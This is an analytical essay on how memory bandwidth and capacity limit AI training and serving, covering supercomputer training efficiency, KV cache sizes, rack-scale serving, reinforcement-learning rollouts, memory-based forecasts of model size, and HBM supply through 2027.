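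Some large runs need only simple splitting. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model trained on 795 billion tokens on Frontier. The model reuses the same layers many times, so it has few parameters for the arithmetic it does, and data parallelism with a divided optimizer state and recomputation was enough. By contrast, the atmospheric model on JUPITER uses four kinds of parallelism, even though the state for its 2.4 billion parameters takes 38 gigabytes and would fit on one chip. This is presumably because its detailed maps of the atmosphere produce so many activations.

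Singh, Singhania and colleagues ran the widest range of tests. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), they used the same training program, AxoNN, on Frontier, Alps and Perlmutter, an American machine with A100s. The next table compares their largest runs with others. The older figures for Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer, come from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). The figures for JUPITER and its prototype come from *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which covers small language models.

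| Machine | Parameters | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | 530 billion | 2,240 to 3,360 | 40% to 36% |
| Frontier, Dash and colleagues | 1 trillion | up to 3,072 | 32% |
| Frontier, AxoNN | 320 billion | 32,768 | 22% |
| Perlmutter, AxoNN | 40 billion | 4,096 | 49% |
| Alps, AxoNN | 60 billion | 6,144 | 23% |
| Alps, Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 2,048 | 20% to 33% |
| JUPITER and prototype | small models | hundreds | 32% to 40% |

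These shares aren't strictly comparable, partly because the AxoNN figures appear to count recomputed operations as useful work. Singh and colleagues estimate that 8,192 of Frontier's dies could train an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days. By the 6ND formula, which counts 6 FLOP per parameter and token, that is 28 percent of peak, about three quarters of the 36 percent they report. Recomputation would explain the difference, since it raises the count to 8 FLOP. Chips also differ in how much of their advertised peak they can reach. The best matrix multiplication they measured reached 65 percent of peak on a Frontier die and 90 percent on an A100.

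Some of the loss comes from slow arithmetic routines rather than from memory or communication. One type of matrix multiplication in the 320-billion-parameter model ran at 6 percent of peak on Frontier until AxoNN switched to a different routine. That change alone cut the time spent on arithmetic from 30 to 13 seconds per step.

### Where the price rises

AxoNN ran the same 40-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips in each of three machines, so we can compare the effects of memory and network. The table gives both per million FLOP/s of peak 16-bit speed. Its last column is a percentage of the speed of the fastest matrix multiplication on each chip.

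| Machine | HBM, bytes | Network, bytes per second | Share of advertised peak | Share of reachable peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 334 | 65 | 38% | 58% |
| Perlmutter | 128 | 80 | 49% | 54% |
| Alps | 97 | 25 | 27% | 33% |

Frontier has 2.6 times as much memory per FLOP/s as Perlmutter but gets only a slightly higher share of its reachable peak. Alps has three quarters of Perlmutter's memory per FLOP/s but less than a third of its network bandwidth, and it gets a much lower share of its reachable peak. Network bandwidth therefore seems to explain the differences better than memory does. A comparison of three machines running different software isn't proof, but the model state took up only 0.16 gigabytes per chip, so a shortage of memory capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

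Efficiency also falls as the number of chips grows. On Frontier, AxoNN reached 41 percent of peak on 512 dies, 36 percent on 8,192, 32 percent on 16,384 and 22 percent on 32,768. On Alps, it stayed at 31 percent up to 2,048 chips, then fell to 27 percent on 4,096 and 23 percent on 6,144. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop on Frontier to growing communication overhead.

A fixed batch makes this worse, because adding chips leaves less work for each one. The largest AxoNN runs all used 16.8 million tokens per step, the equivalent of about 4,100 tokens per chip on 4,096 chips but only 512 on 32,768. The decline on Alps begins close to the 3,960 tokens per chip at which chips using ZeRO stage 3 would start waiting for the network, but this may be a coincidence because AxoNN divides the work differently. On Selene, where the batch was also fixed, going from 2,240 to 3,360 chips lowered each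 chip's speed by 10 percent.

Efficiency falls much less when the batch grows with the machine. Vooturi and colleagues scaled their 220-billion-parameter model on Aurora from 384 to 12,288 tiles. Efficiency fell to about 90 percent by roughly 1,500 tiles and stayed there. Singh and colleagues list an earlier run in which Google reached 45 percent of peak on more than 50,000 TPU chips, with a batch of 417 million tokens. Few developers would want a batch that large, since it is likely to exceed the critical batch size.

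Better networks and software can also postpone the decline in efficiency, so it starts at different points on different clusters. Singh and colleagues cite MegaScale, a commercial training system that reached 55 percent of peak on 12,288 A100s with a 175-billion-parameter model and only about 1,000 tokens per chip.

Most of the efficiency loss at this scale comes from using more chips to finish sooner, rather than from fitting the model into memory. The 320-billion-parameter model on Frontier has 5.1 terabytes of state, which 80 dies could hold, but AxoNN used 32,768. Larger memories would allow simpler layouts, but the chips would still have to combine their gradients after every step. Limited memory adds overhead even on far fewer chips, amounting to a few percent with selective recomputation or a third with full recomputation. On the public machines, splitting models of up to a trillion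 parameters across hundreds to a few thousand chips worked well. With batches of about 16 million tokens, the efficiency losses began to grow at around 4,000 chips on Alps and became severe between 16,000 and 32,000 dies on Frontier.

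## Memory limits when models are run

In the training runs on Frontier and Alps, each chip processed hundreds or thousands of tokens per step. A finished model answering a user writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the system has to read all the weights the token passes through, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight.

The memory problem arises mainly when a model generates its response. The model can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, so reading the prompt uses a chip much as training does. Ma and Patterson note that companies often run the two phases on different servers.

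### Bandwidth limits the speed of writing

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP for every active parameter. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so the chip does one operation for each byte it reads. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte, it could do about 295 operations. Tejinder Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, concludes that a chip serving one user can never use more than a fraction of one percent of its arithmetic, however good the software is. The upper limit on speed is

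tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

MiniMax-M3 is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and configuration. The Chinese company MiniMax released it in June 2026. It stores about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. With 8-bit weights, it has to read 23 gigabytes per token. A server with eight H100s has a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second, so one user gets at most

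26.8 × 10^12 ÷ (23 × 10^9) = 1,165 tokens per second

Even at that speed, the server would use only 0.3 percent of its 8-bit peak. Real speeds are much lower, because the chips also have to exchange results in every layer.

Gholami and colleagues showed the effect on an ordinary Intel processor by comparing GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of nearly the same size that processes a whole text at once. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took significantly longer because it had to fetch far more data from memory.

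Serving many users together helps, because the system can read each weight once and use it for all of them. For a dense model, an H100 needs about 295 users at a time before its arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The same calculation gives about 140 users for the older V100 and 400 for Rubin at 8 or 4 bits. As arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, operators need more simultaneous users to make full use of a chip's arithmetic.

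Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous users to balance arithmetic with reading weights. M3 sends each token to 4 of its 128 experts. If the tokens spread evenly, 64 users together use 87 percent of the experts, so the system has to read most of the stored parameters, but each expert processes only two tokens on average. An H100 server would need about 5,500 simultaneous users to reach the balance with M3. Sparse models use more memory to reduce arithmetic, although this phase already has arithmetic capacity to spare.

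### The size of the KV cache

Each user also needs memory of their own. To write a token, the model compares it with the earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer has a key, which it uses in the comparison, and a value, which holds what that token contributes to the result. Recomputing them for every new token would be very slow, so the system stores them in the KV cache. Its size for each token of text is

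bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers its key contains. MiniMax's configuration file gives M3 60 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 16 bits, that makes

2 × 60 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 122,880 bytes per token

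The table multiplies this by the length of the text and the number of users.

| Tokens per user | 1 user, gigabytes | 100 users, gigabytes | 1,000 users, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.0 | 101 | 1,007 |
| 131,072 | 16.1 | 1,611 | 16,106 |
| 1,048,576 | 129 | 12,885 | 128,849 |

The last row shows the longest text M3 accepts. The model's weights take up 428 gigabytes at 8 bits, so four users with texts of that length need more memory than the model itself. It would take 5,500 users to keep an H100 server's arithmetic units busy. Even with short texts, they would need 5.5 terabytes of memory, and the server has 0.64. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle because the server doesn't have enough memory for that many users.

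In the simplest designs, the system also has to read the user's whole cache for every token it writes. M3's predecessor, MiniMax-M2, works this way. It has 62 layers and 8 key-value heads, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 9.8 billion active parameters. Its cache grows by 254 kilobytes per token, so beyond about 38,600 tokens, reading one user's cache takes longer than reading the active weights at 8 bits. At the maximum length of 196,608 tokens, the cache is 50 gigabytes and the top speed falls to a sixth of what the weights alone would allow. Serving more users at once doesn't reduce the cache reading per user, because each user has a separate cache.

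### Designs that shrink the cache

Every factor in the formula is a design choice, and developers have reduced all of them. Early models gave each head its own keys and values. According to Tejinder Singh, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 stored 0.82 megabytes per token this way, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 0.33 because eight heads share each key and value. DeepSeek-V2 compresses each layer's keys and values into one short list of numbers and stores 0.07 megabytes per token.

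Another way to save memory is to let only some layers keep the whole text. Sliding-window layers look back over a fixed number of tokens, while linear-attention layers summarise everything so far in a fixed-size record. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a hybrid model of this kind that keeps a growing cache in a quarter of its layers and so needs about a quarter of the memory. But the guide also reports that the serving software has to manage two kinds of memory, and that missing support for the linear layers crashed a training run.

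Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the cache per token for models with downloadable weights. The table shows six of these models from 2026, all at 16 bits, with the total cache for a text of 1,048,576 tokens calculated from his figures.

| Model | Stored parameters, billions | Cache per token, kilobytes | Cache for a million tokens, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 | 123 | 129 |
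| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 83 | 87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 34 | 35 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The size of the cache per token depends little on the size of the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than six times as many parameters as M3 but needs only about a quarter as much cache per token.

DeepSeek has shrunk the key-value cache the most. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for texts of a million tokens, the V4 models' cache is about 2 percent the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads. V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, also shares keys and values between layers and stores them in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives its cache size as 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than the company's first model needed. A million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes, apart from a small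 part of the cache that doesn't grow with the text. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit cache. It made these changes because large caches were straining its HBM and flash storage, which is good evidence that memory constrained the design.

Sparse attention mainly reduces how much the system reads. In 57 of M3's 60 layers, each head reads only 16 selected blocks of 128 tokens. With a million tokens of text, M3 reads about 6.7 gigabytes of keys and values for each new token, a twentieth of what it stores, plus an index for choosing the blocks. MiniMax reports that M3 generates text 15 times as fast as M2 at that length. But the whole cache has to stay in memory because any block might be useful for a later token, and the index adds to it. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* report that K3.1 Pro's cache grew from 27 to 33 kibibytes per token when sparse attention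 replaced full attention in 24 layers. The difference is exactly one 128-number index entry for each of those layers.

Operators can also save memory without changing the model. Older serving software wasted 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory because it reserved space for the longest answer a user might get. Allocating cache memory in small blocks reduces the waste to less than 4 percent. Deleting the cache entries that seem least useful saves more, but Singh warns that a model can then fail abruptly when the answer depends on a passage whose entries were deleted.

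### What fits in one server or rack

An operator can split the weights and caches over several chips, as in training, but a user is waiting for every token. Each exchange between chips in M3 carries 6,144 numbers per token, or 12 kilobytes. An H100's links within a server can send that in 14 nanoseconds and PCIe can send it in 96, so even PCIe has enough bandwidth. The delay before each message arrives matters far more. With two exchanges in each of 60 layers, an extra 10 microseconds per exchange would add 1.2 milliseconds to every token, which is more than the 0.86 milliseconds eight H100s need to read the active weights.

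Engineers therefore try to fit each copy of a model into one scale-up domain, a group of chips connected by links fast enough for the chips to work on the same token together. For years this domain was usually a server with eight chips, but it can now be a rack with 72. The table shows how many users each could serve with M3, assuming 8-bit weights, a 16-bit cache and no memory set aside for temporary data.

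| Scale-up domain | HBM, terabytes | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Users with 8,192 tokens | Users with 131,072 tokens | Users with 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 27 | 210 | 13 | 1 |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 | 64 | 1,860 | 116 | 14 |
| 72 B300s | 20.7 | 576 | 20,170 | 1,260 | 157 |
| 72 Rubins | 20.7 | 1,584 | 20,170 | 1,260 | 157 |

The rack of B300s has nine times as many chips as the B300 server but room for about eleven times as many users, because it stores only one copy of the weights. Larger models may fit only in the rack. At 8 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, too much for either server. At 4 bits they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the B300 server but not in the H100 one.

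The total memory of a cluster is a poor guide to how large a model it can practically serve. Colossus had 24.8 petabytes of HBM in 2025, but if its H100s are in standard servers, nearly half of that memory is in separate pools of 0.64 terabytes. Adding servers lets a company run more copies of a model and so serve more users, but it doesn't make a larger model practical to serve. From the H100 server to the B300 rack, the memory of a scale-up domain grew 32-fold in about three years, while memory per 16-bit FLOP/s grew by less than half. So far, linking more chips closely has increased the size of models that companies can serve much more than any change in a single chip's memory per FLOP/s has.

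This limit affects speed and cost, and engineers can get around it. A pipeline can spread a model over several servers if users accept the delay, and overnight jobs don't need fast answers. Ma and Patterson also mention that mixture-of-experts models and long texts already push operators towards larger systems.

Adding memory capacity without adding bandwidth can make answers slower. If M2 runs on the rack of B300s and its caches fill the memory, the chips have to read everything in memory each time they generate the users' next tokens. Each user then gets at most 28 tokens per second, or 76 on a rack of Rubins. If each user had 32,768 tokens of text, the rack could hold the caches of about 2,460 users, and the B300s would still be using less than 3 percent of their 16-bit peak.

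### Generation as part of training

Developers now also run models to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at each task, such as a mathematics problem or a coding task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch of attempts. The limits on generating tokens therefore also limit training.

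Several teams have measured the share of time this takes, which rises with the length of the answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the clearest comparison because it covers two stages of the same project. In the first stage, with short answers, writing them took 37 percent of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 23 percent for one with 30 billion. In the second stage, which trained long reasoning, it took 81 and 87 percent, respectively.

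*History Rhymes* (2025) found even higher shares. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, writing them took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that writing answers can take 70 percent of the computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and attributes the slow speed mainly to limited HBM bandwidth.

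Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found lower shares in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, where they timed the first 60 training steps on two workloads. Writing answers took 49 percent of the time on the workload with fairly short answers and 58 percent on the one with longer reasoning. Most of the models in these measurements are small, so the results don't establish the share for the largest models, though those models also write long answers.

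If writing text takes 80 percent of each training step and memory bandwidth limits all of it, doubling the arithmetic speed shortens the step by at most 10 percent, while doubling the bandwidth could shorten it by 40 percent. A chip with more FLOP/s but the same memory is therefore little improvement for this kind of training.

However, some of the time is spent waiting for the slowest answers. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), half of the answers from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were ready within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish could stand idle for 76 percent of the writing phase. Better scheduling can recover part of this idle time, so the measured shares overstate how much of the problem is due to memory.

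Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a model can write a single long answer. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight. If it writes one token at a time, it must read the weights again for each token, so an answer of 16,384 tokens takes at least 78 seconds, even after all the other answers are finished.

Memory capacity matters too, because many attempts run at once. If 512 tasks had 16 attempts each, and every attempt reached 16,384 tokens, M3's caches would fill 16.5 terabytes. One rack of B300s could hold both the caches and the weights. The same job would need 78 H100 servers, and their copies of the weights would fill 33 terabytes, twice as much as the caches.

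Developers can reduce the waiting by starting the next attempts before the training software has finished adjusting the parameters. The attempts then come from a slightly outdated model, which can make the adjustments less accurate. Developers can also use a smaller cache, such as the 4-bit cache in *KV4-RL* (2026). But Gholipour and colleagues warn that training needs the exact probability of each token the model wrote. If the serving software calculates slightly different probabilities from the training software, the error feeds into the parameters, so a shortcut that users of a finished model would never notice can harm training.

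For any of this to matter, reinforcement learning must also be a large part of total training. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other stages combined. But that project started from existing models, so these figures leave out the original training, which would have taken by far the most GPU-hours.

### Hardware for writing tokens

Ma and Patterson think today's AI chips are poorly suited to generating tokens. The chips combine very fast arithmetic with links that favour high bandwidth over low latency, but generating tokens mostly requires more memory, faster memory and lower-latency links. Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research.

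High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. By one estimate, a stack would hold 512 gigabytes and deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second, the same bandwidth as a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack. Eight chips with eight such stacks each would hold 33 terabytes, more than the HBM in a rack of Rubins. But flash takes microseconds to begin a read and wears out after repeated writing. It therefore suits weights, which don't change while the model runs, but can't replace the HBM that holds the KV cache.

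A full flash stack would also take 313 milliseconds to read, compared with 29 for the HBM4 stack. A dense model that filled the flash stack could generate only about three tokens per second for each user. Flash therefore looks most useful for very sparse models, which read only a small part of their weights for each token. Serving many users at once would reduce that advantage, because their tokens together would use most of the model's experts.

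Two of the other proposals bring processors closer to the memory. The first, processing near memory, puts small processors on separate chips beside the DRAM. Ma and Patterson prefer this to building processors into the memory chips, because building them in would require software to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. The second proposal stacks a processor directly above or below the memory. This shortens the wires and saves power, but the stack is harder to cool. Since writing tokens needs little arithmetic, the processor could run slowly to stay cool.

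The fourth proposal is to redesign networks to shorten delays, for example by having fewer steps between any two chips. All four are still research directions, and Ma and Patterson don't test any of them on a running model.

Some companies have tried to avoid DRAM by keeping the weights in SRAM on the processor chip. SRAM is extremely fast but usually needs six transistors for each bit, so it takes up much more space than DRAM. According to Cerebras, its WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a B300. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second.

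At those capacities, M3's 8-bit weights alone would fill ten of Cerebras's wafers or about 1,860 of Groq's chips. One user's cache for a million tokens would fill three more wafers. Ma and Patterson write that large language models soon outgrew the memory on these chips, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

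## Forecasts of model size that rest on memory

The simplest forecast, extrapolated from the supercomputer trend, is that models will soon have to stop growing. It assumes that memory per FLOP/s keeps falling, that AI clusters follow the same trend as the TOP500, and that a model needs memory in proportion to the arithmetic used to train it.

The first premise has roughly held, although the leading machines' ratios have been scattered since 2022. The second is half true, since memory per 16-bit FLOP/s on Nvidia's flagship chips did fall, but by 11 to 15 percent a year instead of 25. The third is false, because the memory needed for compute-optimal training grows only as the square root of the arithmetic. If a developer's arithmetic grows fourfold each year and memory per FLOP/s falls by a quarter, the developer's total memory triples each year while the model state only doubles, leaving more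 spare memory every year.

The argument is stronger if growth in arithmetic slows to a factor of 1.4 a year, the pace that *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts once spending stops rising. Memory would then grow by 5 percent a year and the need for it by 18 percent. But a million H100s have about 77 times the memory needed for the 32-fold sparse model they would train, and at those rates the need would take 36 years to catch up.

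### A bandwidth forecast from 2023

In *The Transistor Cliff* (June 2023), Constantin made a related forecast based on memory bandwidth. The best training runs on A100s used about 60 percent of the chips' peak speed. She attributed the remaining 40 percent to moving data, which would take up about two and a half months of a six-month run. Over twenty years, bandwidth had grown 30-fold and FLOP/s 90,000-fold. She calculated that if developers accepted at most a doubling of the time spent moving data, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which she wrote "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040."

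OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The name proves little, but compute had already passed the limit. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest models trained in 2024 at about 3 × 10^26, a 15-fold increase. (The limits of 3 and 17 are also close to the growth in bandwidth alone. Allowing the time to double would have raised them to about 7 and 36, still too low for 2030.)

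The mistake was to treat the bandwidth of one memory system as a limit on the whole training run. Each added chip has its own memory, and a chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Constantin noted that she had assumed a constant batch size in her calculation, but batches have grown as the machines have. She also doubted that heat would allow stacks of more than 12 memory dies, and manufacturers now make stacks of 16.

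She did list ways around the limit, including FlashAttention and removing duplicate copies of the model state. If these eased the memory bottleneck tenfold, she wrote, compute could grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030. That scenario has turned out much closer to the truth.

New kinds of memory were another possible solution, but they have been slower to arrive. One candidate around 2021 was NRAM, which stores bits by pushing carbon nanotubes together or apart. Its developer, Nantero, expected it to hold 640 megabits per square millimetre in each layer, about twice the density of Micron's newest DRAM, with as many as 128 layers. The main AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google still use stacked DRAM. The forecast that DRAM would hold back AI hardware before transistors did has good support today, but engineers have so far got around the problem with faster links and better software.

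### From rack memory to parameter counts

A more careful forecast starts with the memory available to one copy of a model, rather than the total memory of a cluster. It estimates the number of parameters that will fit in that memory and the number developers will want, then takes the smaller of the two.

The number that fits depends on how fast the model has to answer. Suppose each user should get up to 80 tokens per second, and the model produces three tokens on each pass by predicting several at once. It then has 37.5 milliseconds for a pass through all its layers. Suppose also that a pipeline spreads those layers over N racks, with half of each rack's memory for weights and half for KV caches. At each rack, the chips read all the weights but only the caches of the users whose tokens are there at that moment, which is 1/N of the total. If reading a rack's whole memory takes time T, a pass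 takes

N × (T ÷ 2 + T ÷ 2N) = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

A rack of 72 GB200 chips takes 24 milliseconds to read all its memory, so the pipeline can have two racks. A Rubin rack takes 13 milliseconds, which allows four. If 4-bit weights fill half the memory, a rack stores one parameter per byte of its total HBM. The two GB200 racks can therefore hold 28 trillion parameters, and the four Rubin racks 83 trillion.

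The model size developers will want depends on training compute. A 300-megawatt cluster running for three months at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak provides about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is plausible for the largest models of 2026. Three gigawatts of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's B200 generation, would provide 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model in 2028. The forecast assumes that the best number of training tokens per active parameter is 120 for a model that stores 8 parameters for each active one, and 240 for a model that stores 30.

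For 2026, this gives an 8-fold sparse model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, just over 10 trillion stored parameters and 160 trillion training tokens. The 30-fold sparse model of 2028 would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and need 900 trillion tokens. If developers have only 200 trillion different tokens, they are short by a factor of 4.5. The forecast assumes that the developer makes up for this in equal parts, by going through the data 2.1 times and making the model 2.1 times larger. The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion stored ones.

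| Year | Training FLOP | Stored per active parameter | Active, trillions | Stored, trillions | Limit from memory, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 (two H100 servers) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 | 1.3 | 10 | 28 (two GB200 racks) |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 3.8 | 30 | 83 (four Rubin racks) |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 7.9 | 240 | 442 (four Kyber racks) |

Kyber is a planned Nvidia rack for Rubin Ultra, the chip after Rubin. In this forecast, memory was a serious limit in 2024, when the best model for the available compute was three times too large to serve at the target speed. By 2028, compute is the limit. Extending the same method to 2031 gives 1.4 quadrillion stored parameters, but that figure depends on guesses about chips Nvidia hasn't released.

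The jump from 10 to 240 trillion parameters looks less plausible when broken into its parts, because most of it comes from assumptions about design and data. Training compute grows only 15-fold, which by itself would make the model 3.9 times larger. Greater sparsity multiplies the stored parameters by another 2.7, after allowing for the extra text that sparser models need. The data shortfall multiplies them by a further 2.1.

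### How firm is the 2028 figure?

Changing those assumptions, with the same 2 × 10^28 FLOP, gives very different models:

| Assumption | Active, trillions | Stored, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 7.9 | 240 |
| 400 trillion different tokens instead of 200 | 5.6 | 167 |
| Repeat the data 4.5 times and don't enlarge the model | 3.7 | 112 |
| 8-fold sparsity | 9.4 | 75 |
| 8-fold sparsity, repeat the data 3.2 times | 5.3 | 42 |

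There is little evidence for splitting the shortfall evenly. If five repetitions work as well for very large datasets as they did in smaller experiments, developers have no reason to enlarge the model. They may also have more data than the forecast assumes. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use. However, some of that data may be less useful for training than ordinary text.

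The hardware is also in doubt. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that problems with a circuit board had delayed the rack. The board connects the rack's computing trays to its switching trays and replaces more than 20,000 cables. According to the Chinese news article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙), the board has 78 layers and the delay is more than 12 months. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap design and the larger version of Rubin Ultra, leaving a version with about half the performance. Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

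If SemiAnalysis is right, few Kyber racks will be in use in 2028, and a model with 240 trillion parameters would be too large for four Rubin racks. Kyber racks that arrived on schedule but with half the planned memory per chip would also be slightly too small, with room for 221 trillion parameters. But the 8-fold sparse model with 75 trillion parameters would fit in the Rubin racks. The results in *Parameters vs FLOPs* suggest that 30-fold sparsity uses compute about twice as efficiently as 8-fold sparsity. The delay would therefore reduce effective compute by at most a factor of two, or about half a year's growth at the recent pace. The loss would probably be smaller, because high sparsity helps less when data are scarce.

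The forecast also depends more on bandwidth than on capacity. Ignoring the rounding to whole racks, the largest model that fits has

parameters = 0.075 seconds × bandwidth − capacity

with bandwidth in bytes per second and capacity in bytes, both for one rack. By this formula, more memory at the same bandwidth makes the limit *lower*. A GB300 rack has half as much memory again as a GB200 rack, but the forecast allows it 21 trillion parameters instead of 28 trillion. The reason is that the forecast fills the other half of the memory with caches, and reading them takes time. A real operator could leave some of that memory empty, so the drop is artificial, but the dependence on bandwidth is real.

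Operators might also get past the limit by spreading experts over many racks, much as DeepSeek spread its V3 model's experts over many servers. Tokens would then have to cross the slower network between racks twice in every layer, which would make it hard to answer quickly.

The forecast for 2026 is hard to check because the developers of the largest closed models don't publish parameter counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion stored parameters, is among the largest models anyone can download, but its size is weak evidence of what a developer with a 300-megawatt cluster has built.

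### The supply of HBM

Epoch AI's 2024 study treated memory as a limit on how many chips manufacturers could make, rather than on the size of a model. It examined whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would lead to a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's output, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million.

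Epoch AI expected there to be enough silicon wafers. It identified two bottlenecks, HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins HBM stacks to a processor. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a year later, and then by 60 percent a year through 2026. One analyst firm projected that HBM output would grow by 45 percent a year until 2028, while SK hynix expected demand to grow by 60 percent. Epoch AI concluded that output of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Its median projection allowed a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Epoch AI thought power would become a limit before chips did.

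The warning about HBM has held up well. Epoch AI noted that much of HBM's early growth came from switching production lines from ordinary DRAM, and that shift later helped cause the shortage of 2025 and 2026. It is harder to say whether memory is now a tighter limit than power, since slow data-centre construction is also holding back AI spending.

The growth rates look too low so far. Epoch AI later estimated that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If HBM output had grown by 45 percent a year, the cumulative total shipped would only have doubled each year over the first three years. Even if chip output had doubled every year, the cumulative number of chips shipped would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, and faster memory on each chip would have to account for the rest. Output growth has therefore been near or above the top of Epoch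 AI's range.

Memory supply for 2027 looks tight. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported in August that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiations over 2027 capacity. 鲍, in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*, makes the stronger claim that Samsung, Micron and SK hynix had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for the year. Buyers typically got 60 to 70 percent of what they wanted. The chairman of SK Group expected demand for AI chips to grow by 60 to 100 percent in 2027 and demand for memory by 50 to 60 percent.

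These forecasts come from sellers, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. But Ganglani reports that the company's shares had lost half their value since mid-year because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

A shortage of HBM also gives chip designers a reason to use less of it per FLOP/s, so that a limited supply can support more compute. A hundred million H100s would need 8 exabytes of HBM, while Rubin chips with the same total 8-bit speed would need 3.3. If HBM output grows by 45 to 60 percent a year and memory per FLOP/s falls by 15 percent a year, the computing power that manufacturers can add each year grows by 70 to 90 percent. This rate is still far below the trend of fourfold growth, so the largest runs could stay on the trend only by lasting longer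 or using a growing share of the world's chips.

Nvidia may already be making this trade. *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, from Tom's Hardware, describes designs with as little as 192 gigabytes, a third less than Rubin has. If such a chip kept Rubin's bandwidth, a pipeline could have seven racks instead of four and hold 97 trillion parameters, slightly more than with Rubin. However, each rack would have less room for users' caches, so the pipeline would serve fewer users.

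### Do the largest machines still matter?

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that very large models aren't worth their cost. He helped support the training of one at Microsoft. In February 2025 OpenAI released a very large model, evidently GPT-4.5, priced at 15 times as much per token as its mainstream model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had shut the larger model down by July. But its first reasoning model, which Lockwood thinks it trained on a smaller and older machine, had been a success. He concludes that developers now do better by making models smarter than by making them bigger, and that the giant clusters still under construction are mostly sunk cost.

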